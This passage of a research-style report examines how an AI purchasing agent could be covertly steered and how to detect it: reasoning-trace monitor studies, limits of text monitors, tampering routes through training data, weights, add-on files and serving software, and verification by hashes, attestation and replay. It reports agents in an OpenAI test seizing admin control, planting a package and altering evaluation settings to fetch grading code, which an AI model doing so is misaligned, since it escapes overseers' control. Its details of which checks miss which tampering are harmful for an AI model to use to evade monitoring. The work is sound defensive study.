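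To see whether influences really go missing from necessary reasoning, Bürger and colleagues had open models diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They removed one fact from the prompt and compared the results. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that must owe something to the fact. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not. R is then 20%, so the model should credit the patient's sex in at least a fifth of the traces that lead to a correct diagnosis. The researchers also required that the model have less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. This rules out the possibility that it was justifying an answer it already had.

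For Qwen3-8B, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never credited either.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the model reason without the fact, stopped it once its answer had settled, added the fact, and asked for the answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The fact had therefore influenced the answer mostly by changing which reasoning steps the model wrote, although the model did not name this influence.

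So a change can act through the text without being visible in it. Steering might work the same way, by shifting many small word choices towards B so that no single sentence shows the steering.

The study tested only harmless influences, on models with at most 31 billion weights. The researchers also left out facts that changed the share of correct diagnoses by less than 8 percentage points, partly because they thought such a small effect might only tip a choice that was already close, and a monitorable model might not have to report that. But an attack on the purchasing agent may do no more than tip a close choice. The researchers' method can show that some diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, but not which ones.

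### Influence that goes unmentioned without an attacker

Researchers noticed such omissions before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as the order of the answer options. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the feature affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their reasoning.

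In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often this happens in current open reasoning models. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. For the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, Young searched the reasoning, and then the answer shown to the user, for words related to the hint.

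In 55.4% of the cases, those words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The 55.4% measures how often only a monitor with access to the reasoning would have found a mention of the hint, not how often such a monitor would have failed. Overall, a monitor that read the raw reasoning would have found a mention in about 88% of the cases, while a customer who saw only the answers would have found one in about 33%. The models differed a great deal. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 answers.

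The 88% is a rough figure. A word search misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges. It can also overcount, because a model might use search words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" for reasons unrelated to the hint. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning should not be called unfaithful merely because it does not mention a hint, since a model does many things at once and a step-by-step account can't be expected to include them all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young's results support this. Both points are fair and give good reason to keep reading traces, but they are less reassuring when the omitted cause is the one thing the reader needs to know.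 Tampering is also harder to find than a hint, because a hint leaves words in the prompt that a monitor can search for.

Duzan and Stickland's main experiment suggests that monitors do worst when nothing prompts the model to think about hiding an influence. They compared three versions of the experiment. In the first, the nudge was a passing remark or an equivalent. In the second, the user told the model to follow the nudge and conceal it. In the third, the nudge was again a passing one, but the developer's instructions told the model to concentrate on the relevant factors. The figures are the share of changed decisions in which the monitor found the influence or, for the rating task, the share of biased conditions in which it did.

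| Task | Told to follow the nudge and hide it | Nudge only in passing | In passing, with an instruction to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 15–19% | Not tested |
| Programming with a free choice of library | 94% | 93% | 57% or 69%, depending on wording |

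Models told to conceal the nudge often mentioned those instructions in their reasoning, where the monitor could find them. A tampered agent has no such instructions to mention. Of the four tasks, the everyday choice is the most similar to the purchasing agent's task, and it has the second-worst results.

A careful company might write an instruction to focus on practical factors. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose a flight for a traveller who had a meeting at 5 p.m. and mentioned that United had been reliable. Without the instruction, the model switched to United and listed reliability among its advantages. With the instruction, it also switched to United but did not mention reliability. It wrote that timing was decisive, because United would give the traveller 5.5 hours before the meeting and the other flight only 30 minutes. Timing is a good reason to choose United, but the timetable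 had been the same before the remark, when the model preferred the other flight.

### Why a trace can resist a change and also carry it

The influences covered so far in this section came from the prompt. When the influence comes from inside the model, the written reasoning has two opposite effects, which *Beyond a Single Direction* separates. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek refused all 100 test requests without intervention. The researchers then steered it away from refusing and varied what happened to its reasoning.

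| Reasoning the model had when it answered | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Its original reasoning | Yes | 39 of 100 |
| None | Yes | 70 of 100 |
| New reasoning, written under steering | Yes | 94 of 100 |
| The same kind of new reasoning | No | 48 of 100 |

The model rereads its original reasoning, so paragraphs that argue for refusing make a refusal more likely, while the steering makes it less likely. Removing those paragraphs makes the steering succeed more often. New reasoning written under steering also makes a refusal less likely. In the last row, the steering is off, but the text it produced was enough to reverse almost half of the refusals.

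If steering reverses a decision after the model has written its original reasoning, the reasoning supports one decision and the model makes another, so a monitor that compares the two can see that something is wrong. If the model wrote its reasoning under steering, the reasoning and the decision agree, so the monitor has to find a fault in the reasoning itself.

The experiment used one small model, and the researchers did not test which passages caused the effect. Developers also deliberately train models to refuse. A model probably has far fewer objections to ordering paper from B, so its original reasoning might counteract tampering less than it did in this experiment.

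Duzan and Stickland also tried steering, in a small test with Qwen3-8B on the programming task. Without steering, the monitor detected the influence of a remark in 90% of switches. Under the most effective steering, that fell to 63%. When the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), detection rose to between 92% and 100%. This is odd, because such prompts had lowered detection in their main experiment.

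The small sample may explain the drop in detection from 90% to 63%. Each condition had only 44 runs, and the percentages represent 18 of 20 switches and 12 of 19. Steering did not reduce detection on the everyday choices. Duzan and Stickland warn that these results are weak evidence about models with misbehaviour built into their weights. The test also did not measure detection of the tampering itself, because nobody asked the monitor whether the model was being steered. Steering made the model less open about a remark in the prompt and hardly changed how often it switched.

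### The most that text can reveal

Better monitors could have caught some of what these missed, but there is a limit to how much any reader can get out of a text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express the limit as

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning trace, and Y is the property the monitor is meant to detect. δ is the gain in accuracy from the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt to the best possible one that also reads the trace. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y once the prompt is known. If it is zero, the trace cannot help any monitor detect Y.

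Anwar and colleagues have properties of the output in mind, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. But the inequality holds for any property, so Y can also be whether someone has tampered with the agent. Suppose half of all purchasing agents are tampered with, and that tampered agents order from B 70% of the time and untampered ones 50% of the time. If both write the same kinds of argument for whichever supplier they choose, the trace reveals only which supplier the agent chose. The best strategy is then to guess "tampered" whenever the order goes to B, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess without reading. The mutual information is about 0.021, measured with natural logarithms, so the formula allows a gain of at most 20.5 percentage points. The actual gain is 10 points, which is the most any text monitor can achieve from a single order.

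The example also shows why a trace can be very informative and still not help a monitor. The trace predicts the order perfectly because it ends by naming the supplier. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry some information about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not enough. The information has to be about the property the monitor is checking for.

Their comparison is with a monitor that sees only the prompt. The same accounting extends to one that also sees the activations, H:

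I(Y; Z, H | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(Y; H | X, Z)

The last term is the information the activations provide beyond what is in the text. It can never be negative, so access to the activations cannot lower the limit. It may raise the limit a great deal, because steering changes the activations directly, even when the text stays the same. The formula does not show whether a real activation monitor can extract that information in practice.

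Real text monitors also perform below their own limit, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to two errors. An information gap occurs when the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do from its reasoning. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor has the right information about what the agent did but misclassifies whether the behaviour has the property being monitored. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. In one of their examples, a misleading justification distracts the monitor from the behaviour itself.

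### Checking facts and conclusions

A monitor that looks only for bad intent can miss tampering, because a tampered agent may have none. A better text monitor would compare each fact stated in the trace with the record, meaning the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the supplier listings as they arrived, not as the agent retells them. It would then check whether each conclusion follows from the facts that match the record. Together, these checks might have caught most of the flips that the judges agreed on in the tool experiments.

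Li and colleagues found with their jury that language models are not dependable at this sort of work, so ordinary software should do as much of the checking as possible. It can compare a rating in the trace with the rating in the listing, or a delivery date with a deadline, and persuasive wording can't change the result. A language model would still have to judge the less precise claims, and someone would need to measure how often it is wrong on traces from untampered agents.

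For the purchasing agent, these checks are strong when B is the worse choice. Suppose B's paper costs 8% more than A's, and the company has told the agent to buy the cheapest paper that will arrive in time. An agent that someone has pushed towards B might write that A is out of stock, which the listing contradicts. Or it might admit that A is cheaper and order from B anyway, which does not follow from the instructions. In either case, the monitor can report a specific error without identifying its cause.

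When the price is the same, every fact in the trace checks out, and the conclusion is harder to judge. Strictly, B's better reviews don't establish that the company should order from B, because A delivers sooner and the instructions don't rank reviews above speed. A monitor strict enough to flag this order would also flag an untampered agent's orders, including those for A, while a lenient one would pass them all. The monitor could also note that the trace leaves out A's faster delivery, but people and untampered models often leave out such things.

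The company can help by setting a tie-breaking rule in advance. If its instructions say that the earlier delivery wins when prices are equal, A is the only correct choice given the listings. Tampering that pushes the agent towards B then has to make it misstate a delivery time or break the rule, and both are visible in the text. No rule will cover every difference between real suppliers, so some ties will remain. For those, the agent could list every supplier that meets the requirements, with a reason for each one it leaves out, and ordinary software could pick from the list at random. Anyone who wants to favour B must then get the agent to leave A off the list, and the monitor can check the agent's reason against A's listing.

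## Where could such a change be made, and who could make it?

Before an AI agent places an order, people have collected its training data, trained it, stored the weights, perhaps attached smaller add-on files, and set up the software that runs it. Someone could introduce a lean towards supplier B at any of these stages. Who could do this depends largely on how the company obtained its agent. If it rents a model from a provider, the provider's staff control nearly everything, and the company controls little beyond its instructions and the tools it connects. If it downloads an open model and runs it itself, its administrators control the weight file and the serving software but had no control over the training data.

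### Training data and stored weights

More people can reach the training data than any other part of a model. Developers first train on huge collections of text, much of it public, and then on smaller, mostly private collections that shape how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), note that an outsider can influence the public part without access to the developer. They cite the security researcher Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights.

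Outsiders have little control over the result, however. They can't tell whether the developer's filters will remove their text, or whether it will have the effect they want. The private collections offer more control, but usually only employees and data suppliers have access to them.

A change made through the training data lasts as long as the model does, because training builds it into the weights. It may last longer if the developer uses the model to write training text for its successor. The only direct evidence is the data, if the developer kept it. Finding a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens is hard, and the finished weight file doesn't show which documents caused the change.

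The weights are easier to guard because they are ordinary files. At a developer, mostly training and infrastructure engineers can overwrite them. At a company that hosts an open model, the server's administrators can, and whoever uploaded the copy that the company downloaded could have altered it earlier. The change survives restarts and is present in every copy of the altered file until someone installs a good one. The altered file is also evidence, which a defender can compare with the original. Without the original, the defender has no record of what the file's billions of numbers should be.

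### Add-on files, settings and the running computation

Companies often adapt a model by loading a small extra weight file alongside the main one. The engineers who customise the model can usually create and install such files. A change stored in an extra file keeps working as long as the server loads that file. Someone can examine the file, and the server's settings normally list it, but the main weight file does not change.

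Serving settings determine which version of the model answers, which add-ons it uses, and what its system prompt contains. Product teams change these settings often, so more employees tend to have access to them than to the weights. A change can take effect within minutes and lasts until someone reverses it. An altered system prompt is relatively easy to find because it is text sent to the model with every request. If someone redirects requests to a different model, the prompt looks normal, and an investigator has to rely on the settings history.

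To steer the running computation, someone needs control of the serving software or the machine that runs it. Infrastructure engineers normally have this control, and so does an intruder who has obtained their privileges. Some outsiders also have good reasons to be given access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes levels of access for independent evaluators, from submitting questions, through limited sight of activations, to full access to the weights. It lists "model manipulation" among seven security risks of such access. A developer can reduce that risk by letting evaluators read but not change activations, or by giving them a separate copy of the model that serves no customers.

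Steering can last for a single request. A change held only in the server's memory ends when the program restarts, while a change in the program's code lasts until someone edits the code. By the time a company wonders why it ordered from B, the activations are gone and the weight file may match the original exactly. An investigator would have to look for evidence outside the computation, such as the code history, deployment records and login records. An administrator may be able to alter those too, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs.

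### The same push in a file or in software

These places are less separate than they seem. Many layers in a neural network end by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a bias term, to their result. If z is what the last step of the layer receives, W its weights and b its bias, the layer adds Wz + b to the residual stream. Someone who steers at that point adds αv as well:

h + (Wz + b) + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

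Here h is the stream before the layer adds to it. The right-hand side describes an unsteered model whose bias is b + αv instead of b. Apart from rounding, this model computes the same thing as the steered one for every input. Someone could therefore add the vector either in the serving software or to the bias in the weight file, and the agent would favour B to the same extent.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) uses this for a legitimate purpose. It trains steering vectors and stores them in the model, where each layer adds its vector to its output. One of the models it trained, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 entries in its residual stream, so a vector for one layer adds 4,096 numbers to about 8 billion weights. Many current models have no bias at this point, which is equivalent to b = 0. Adding the push to these models would require new entries in the file, which are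 easier to notice than changed values.

Adding a vector to the stream is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector has the same strength at every position and for every request. Software can apply a vector to only some requests, which a plain bias cannot do. The effect of a bias also depends on where it is in the network. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) considers a bias inside a layer that adds f(Wh + b) to the stream, where f is a nonlinear function. Because b passes through f, the effect of changing it varies with the input.

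An add-on file can produce a push that varies in a limited way. The most common type is called LoRA, and in its smallest form it changes a layer's weights by u aᵀ, the product of two lists of numbers. The layer then computes

(W + u aᵀ)z = Wz + (a · z)u

The second term always points along u, and its strength, a · z, depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore describes such an add-on as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

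A check that covers one place can therefore give a clean result while the same push operates from another.

| Where the push is | Comparing the main weight file with the original | Examining the add-on files | Examining the serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias term in the main weight file | Reveals a difference | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| An add-on file | Finds nothing | Can find it | Shows only that an add-on is in use |
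| A vector added by the serving software | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Can find it |

Behavioural tests, by contrast, might reveal that the agent favours B, but they cannot show whether the change is in the file or the software, because a push of constant strength produces the same behaviour from either.

### Sabotage, subversion and the likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack on a model's integrity, meaning its freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests. They divide subversion into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties, in increasing order of concern.

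The purchasing agent's lean is a form of subversion, most similar to the systematic bias that worries them least. They consider such bias easy to detect because evaluators can repeatedly ask a model about politically sensitive topics. That works because people know roughly which topics to test, but nobody has a list of every supplier, airline or software library that an attacker might want to favour.

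The report names four kinds of attacker. It considers nation states the most likely, because they have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations. It rates insiders (employees with legitimate access) as moderately likely, and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. The fourth is a misaligned AI agent, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, which might tamper with its successor's training.

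A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne fear that executives could be tempted or pressured to give a very capable model a secret loyalty. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of power without accountability. They add that junior researchers are also a risk, because they work directly on the data and weights and attract less notice.

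The report leaves financially motivated criminals off its list of main attackers because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. This may be right for the most advanced developers, which the report is about, but it is less convincing for a company that runs its own purchasing agent. A dishonest supplier would need to influence only that company's orders, and an administrator who takes a bribe already has the necessary access.

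### Do weight changes give themselves away?

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for an attack. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because these leave "clear forensic signatures". Their examples are pruning, which sets many weights to zero and so is obvious in the file, and random noise, which raises the model's loss (its error in predicting text) sharply above the values that developers record during training.

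Both examples damage the model, so they say more about sabotage than subversion. Someone who wants a slight lean towards B has no reason to set weights to zero or to make the model worse at anything else. A rough calculation shows how little of the lean would appear in the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be A or B. An untampered model gives each a probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A tampered model that gives B 60% and A 40% has an average loss of

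−½(ln 0.6 + ln 0.4) ≈ 0.714

The loss on that one token rises by about 0.02. If one token in a million in the test text is such a choice, the overall loss rises by about 0.00000002. A real edit would also disturb other predictions, but it could disturb them far less than random noise would.

The argument about signatures is stronger where a developer has kept the original file, because a direct comparison will show any changed weight, however small the change. But the comparison only protects people who make it, and a company that downloads an open model from an unofficial source may not have anything reliable to compare it with.

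The report treats a closely related attack, the model swap, as more serious. In this attack, an adversary trains a compromised model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend detecting this with checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. For someone checking a server, the installed file differs from the approved one whether the model was swapped or carefully edited, so it is hard to see why editing should rank well below swapping.

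They leave run-time steering out of the attack routes they rank, although their definition of integrity includes the infrastructure that runs the model. They recommend checking periodically that the deployed model matches a reference fingerprint. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal a vector that the serving software adds, so the running computation must be checked separately, for example by replaying it on a trusted copy.

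### Insiders, human and artificial

Most of the people who could make these changes already work for the developer, the provider or the company. Protecting an organisation from people it trusts is called personnel security. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as someone who breaks that trust by acting in a way that could cause harm. They write that most known insiders began to cause harm after they joined, so hiring checks are not enough. They also warn that many established practices are supported by only limited evidence.

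*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, set out five security levels for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five levels for research know-how, matched to five grades of attacker. The first two levels consist of basic security that most developers could adopt quickly. Level 3 introduces formal insider-threat programmes and divides up the network. Levels 4 and 5 require measures such as isolated facilities and government-standard vetting, and some developers might need a government's help to reach these levels. The experts RAND consulted rated human intelligence threats and other risks that do not involve hacking as highly feasible for attackers of every grade.

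Both RAND frameworks mainly address theft, however, and Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for integrity. An employee can edit a weight file without transferring it anywhere, so monitoring for large outgoing transfers would not detect the edit. Vetting and access limits help against both theft and tampering, but permission to change a model needs to be controlled separately from permission to copy it.

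Their own recommendations include separation of duties, meaning that no single person can complete a sensitive change. More than one person would have to authorise a new model before customers use it. An independent person would confirm that the installed model matches the approved version, and a log would record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave. Because of the bias-term equivalence, the same rule should apply to add-on files, settings and serving software. Otherwise, an engineer who needs two signatures to replace the weights could get the same result with a software update that nobody else reviews. The rule also has to bind executives, so at least one approver needs to be someone the chief executive cannot overrule or dismiss for refusing.

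The definition of an insider may also need to cover AI agents. Martin and Mercer suggest replacing "person" with "entity" and describe insiders by characteristics such as intention, outside influence, covertness, timing and access. A tampered purchasing agent fits this description well, since it has legitimate access to the company's money and acts for an outsider without intending any harm.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum about US government agencies, that models with authorised access already meet the usual test for an insider, because official definitions include unwitting harm. Most insider programmes were written for people, though, and may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the damage it can do if both measures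 fail. They are concerned with models that have developed the wrong goals, but monitoring and limiting damage do not depend on why a model misbehaves. Testing might miss tampering carried out afterwards.

An AI agent can also do the tampering. Developers use agents to write and maintain software, and an agent that can update the serving code has the same opportunity to tamper as an engineer with that job. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to attack another model's integrity. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 suggest that access is no longer the obstacle.

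### Real incidents

In the earliest of four relevant cases, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It disputed reports of very large losses and said that its commercial products were unaffected. As in the purchasing example, the accused person had legitimate access. But the intern was accused of sabotaging the training, and engineers tend to notice when training goes wrong. Nobody suggested that the intern was trying to steer the model's later decisions.

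In May 2025, somebody changed Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, while the public was already using it, and it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change, made on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

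This case shows that a rule requiring review is of little use if an employee can bypass it. The change was still much easier to detect than steering would be, because the answers were so out of place that users noticed them almost immediately, and because the cause was text in the model's input. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok told users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real, although a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable evidence. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders can review changes to them, but this would not expose an altered weight or an added vector.

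In the July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report also describes separate activity against the company's own systems. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted software package in an internal store with one it controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the false package. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines and obtained credentials for other internal services. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI added that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

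OpenAI's account of the activity on its own systems describes no change to any model's weights or activations. The agents appear to have been trying to do well on their tests, and they were working in a research environment, not on the machines that serve customers. Still, administrator control and false software under a trusted name are the kinds of access that run-time steering requires. The altered settings are also a concern, because someone who controls a test can make a tampered model pass it. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI after detecting unusual account activity, which supports monitoring the infrastructure as well as the agents' reasoning. The evidence for that day's events comes only from OpenAI. The independent review by METR (2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's systems.

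The fourth case is a legal dispute about what a vendor might do. On 25 September 2026, a US appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could continue to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute began when the company objected to the possible use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent certain military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court did not find that Anthropic had done this. A federal judge in California had separately ruled that the government illegally punished the company for its criticism. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

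The majority's reasoning, whatever its merits in this dispute, applies to any vendor that keeps control of a model after selling access to it. A provider has to update its models and serving software, and a customer who sees only the model's text can't easily tell a routine update from a change made for other reasons. The company that rents its purchasing agent is in the same position as the Pentagon but has far less bargaining power.

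None of these incidents involved activation tampering, and nobody appears to have publicly reported such an attack on a deployed agent. The closest public example was harmless and openly disclosed. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered a version of Claude in which it had strengthened an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge. This showed that a provider can serve the public a model whose computation it has altered. The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. A small push towards a reasonable choice gives customers no reason to complain, and a company that checks only the weight file and the reasoning trace would probably not find it.

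## Can the weights and the running computation be checked against a trusted copy?

A company that suspects its purchasing agent has been tampered with can check the stored weights against a short fingerprint of the approved file. It can also check the running computation against a trusted copy, which is a version of the model that the checker holds, runs separately and believes to be untampered. Neither check depends on how convincing the agent's reasoning is or requires guessing what the attacker wanted. But each covers only part of the path from the weight file to the purchase order.

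### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody is known to have found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the file on the server has the same hash as the approved file, the two can be treated as identical. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses SHA-256 to identify changes to a model's weights. The weight change that made the model lean slightly towards supplier B barely moved its average loss, but it would change the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model would.

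A hash cannot show how large a change is or whether it matters. If the company compresses its model to 4 bits per weight to save memory, the hash changes, so somebody has to approve and record a new hash for every version. Add-on files and settings need their own hashes.

The checker must also get the approved hash from somewhere the attacker can't reach, because someone who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. The developer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that file. Producing a signature that passes should be infeasible without the private key.

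A valid signature therefore proves only that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. An insider who controls the key can sign a model that favours B, and every customer's check will succeed. The check will also succeed if poisoned training data made the model favour B before an honest employee signed the weights.

Both methods examine a stored file, but the server computes with a copy that it has loaded into memory. The threat model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes changes made while the weights are loading and changes made in memory after the first check. In both cases, the file on disk still has the right hash. One answer is to keep checking, as *AttestLLM* (2025) does for models that run on a user's own device. A timer in a protected part of the device regularly requests a check of a few layers. If each round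 covered a random tenth of the layers, a lasting change to one layer would have about a 12% chance of going undetected through 20 rounds.

Repeated checks of the weights still miss steering by the serving software.

### Hardware attestation

A checker can also verify the software through attestation, in which the hardware reports what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current form. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the server's own operating system cannot read or alter. At launch, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, supplies its own report. A remote company can check both the signed measurement and the GPU's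 report before it trusts the machine.

Intel sells processors with this feature, and NVIDIA builds it into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In *PAL\*M* (2026), attestation took only about a second on a prototype that used an Intel server with one NVIDIA GPU.

If someone edits the serving software so that it adds a vector for supplier B, and then restarts the server, the software's measurement changes and attestation can reveal the edit. But the company has to know which measurement to expect. Someone must have read the approved software, confirmed that it does nothing improper, and recorded its measurement. This is easiest with open-source software.

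The launch measurement doesn't necessarily cover the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to cover them without revealing them. The open-source serving software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the signed evidence. The checker can trust the hash because it has already checked the software that computed it.

Attestation can still miss tampering. The measurement describes what the machine loaded at launch, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a bug to alter the running program. Some serving software might also have a legitimate steering feature that reads vectors from a settings file. Unless the evidence also covered those settings, the approved program could pass attestation while pushing the agent towards B.

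Altered firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could also make the hardware report false measurements. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory, and only access controls protect them. Song objects in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor, whose keys, firmware and protection against indirect leaks must all be sound. Attestation also works only on particular chips, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

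### Replaying a recorded request

In a replay check, the checker runs a recorded input and output through a trusted copy to see whether the computation matches. This comes close to showing what the untampered agent would have done with the same order.

Untampered runs of the same request often produce different texts, so running a request again and comparing the outputs is not a reliable check. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001. On a real server, the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling.

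*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different texts. Once two runs differ in one word, such as "reviews" in one and "delivery" in the other, the rest of the two texts may have little in common.

Their method avoids this by having the trusted copy read the recorded input and output in a single pass instead of writing a new text. At every position, the copy computes which token it would have written next, given the recorded text up to that point, so one early difference cannot throw off all the later comparisons. Reading is also three to five times faster than writing, because the model can process many positions at once.

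Random choice is the other source of variation. A model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, and the serving software usually adds random noise before it picks:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the noise for token i, and the temperature T sets how much the noise affects the choice. The software picks the token with the highest zᵢ. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the provider records the seed, the checker can recreate the noise exactly, so only one token is correct at each position, apart from rounding differences.

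The divergence score measures how far the recorded token t* fell short of the token t̂ that the trusted copy would have picked:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

It is zero when the two are the same. The researchers cap very large values so that a few outliers don't dominate the total.

Suppose the next token names the supplier, and the untampered model gives A and B a score of 2.0 each. With T = 1, and noise of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, the totals are 2.5 and 2.2, so the agent should order from A. An attacker raises B's score by 0.4, bringing its total to 2.6, so the agent orders from B. The trusted copy, given the same seed, selects A, and its totals give a divergence score of 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3.

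With other noise, B would have won anyway, and the score would be zero. A push of 0.4 moves an even split to about 60–40, so it changes roughly one order in ten, and only those orders produce a mismatch. A score of 0.3 proves little by itself, because in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, about one honest token in a thousand from Llama-3.1-8B scored above 0.12 to 0.15. A consistent shift towards B would be stronger evidence. In 200 replayed orders, about 20 would go to B where the copy expected A, while rounding differences should favour each supplier about equally.

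The example assumes that the agent makes its choice in a single token. In practice, the trusted copy also takes the agent's reasoning trace as input. If the trace already supports B, the copy may choose B too, and the score for the order itself will be zero. The evidence is then earlier in the trace, where the agent wrote "reviews" and the copy would have written "delivery". The checker therefore needs the raw trace rather than a summary, and the seed used to sample every token.

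A company that runs its own agent could make the comparison much stricter. Karvonen and colleagues point out that special software can remove much of the rounding variation if the model, the serving software and the type of GPU stay the same. The checker can then require an exact match, so a single mismatched token shows that something changed.

### What the replay tests covered

The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. They varied the GPUs and serving software to measure how much honest runs differ, then deliberately introduced faults. They report that over 98% of tokens match in honest runs. The match rate for individual honest setups ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, and was lowest for one model running on different serving software.

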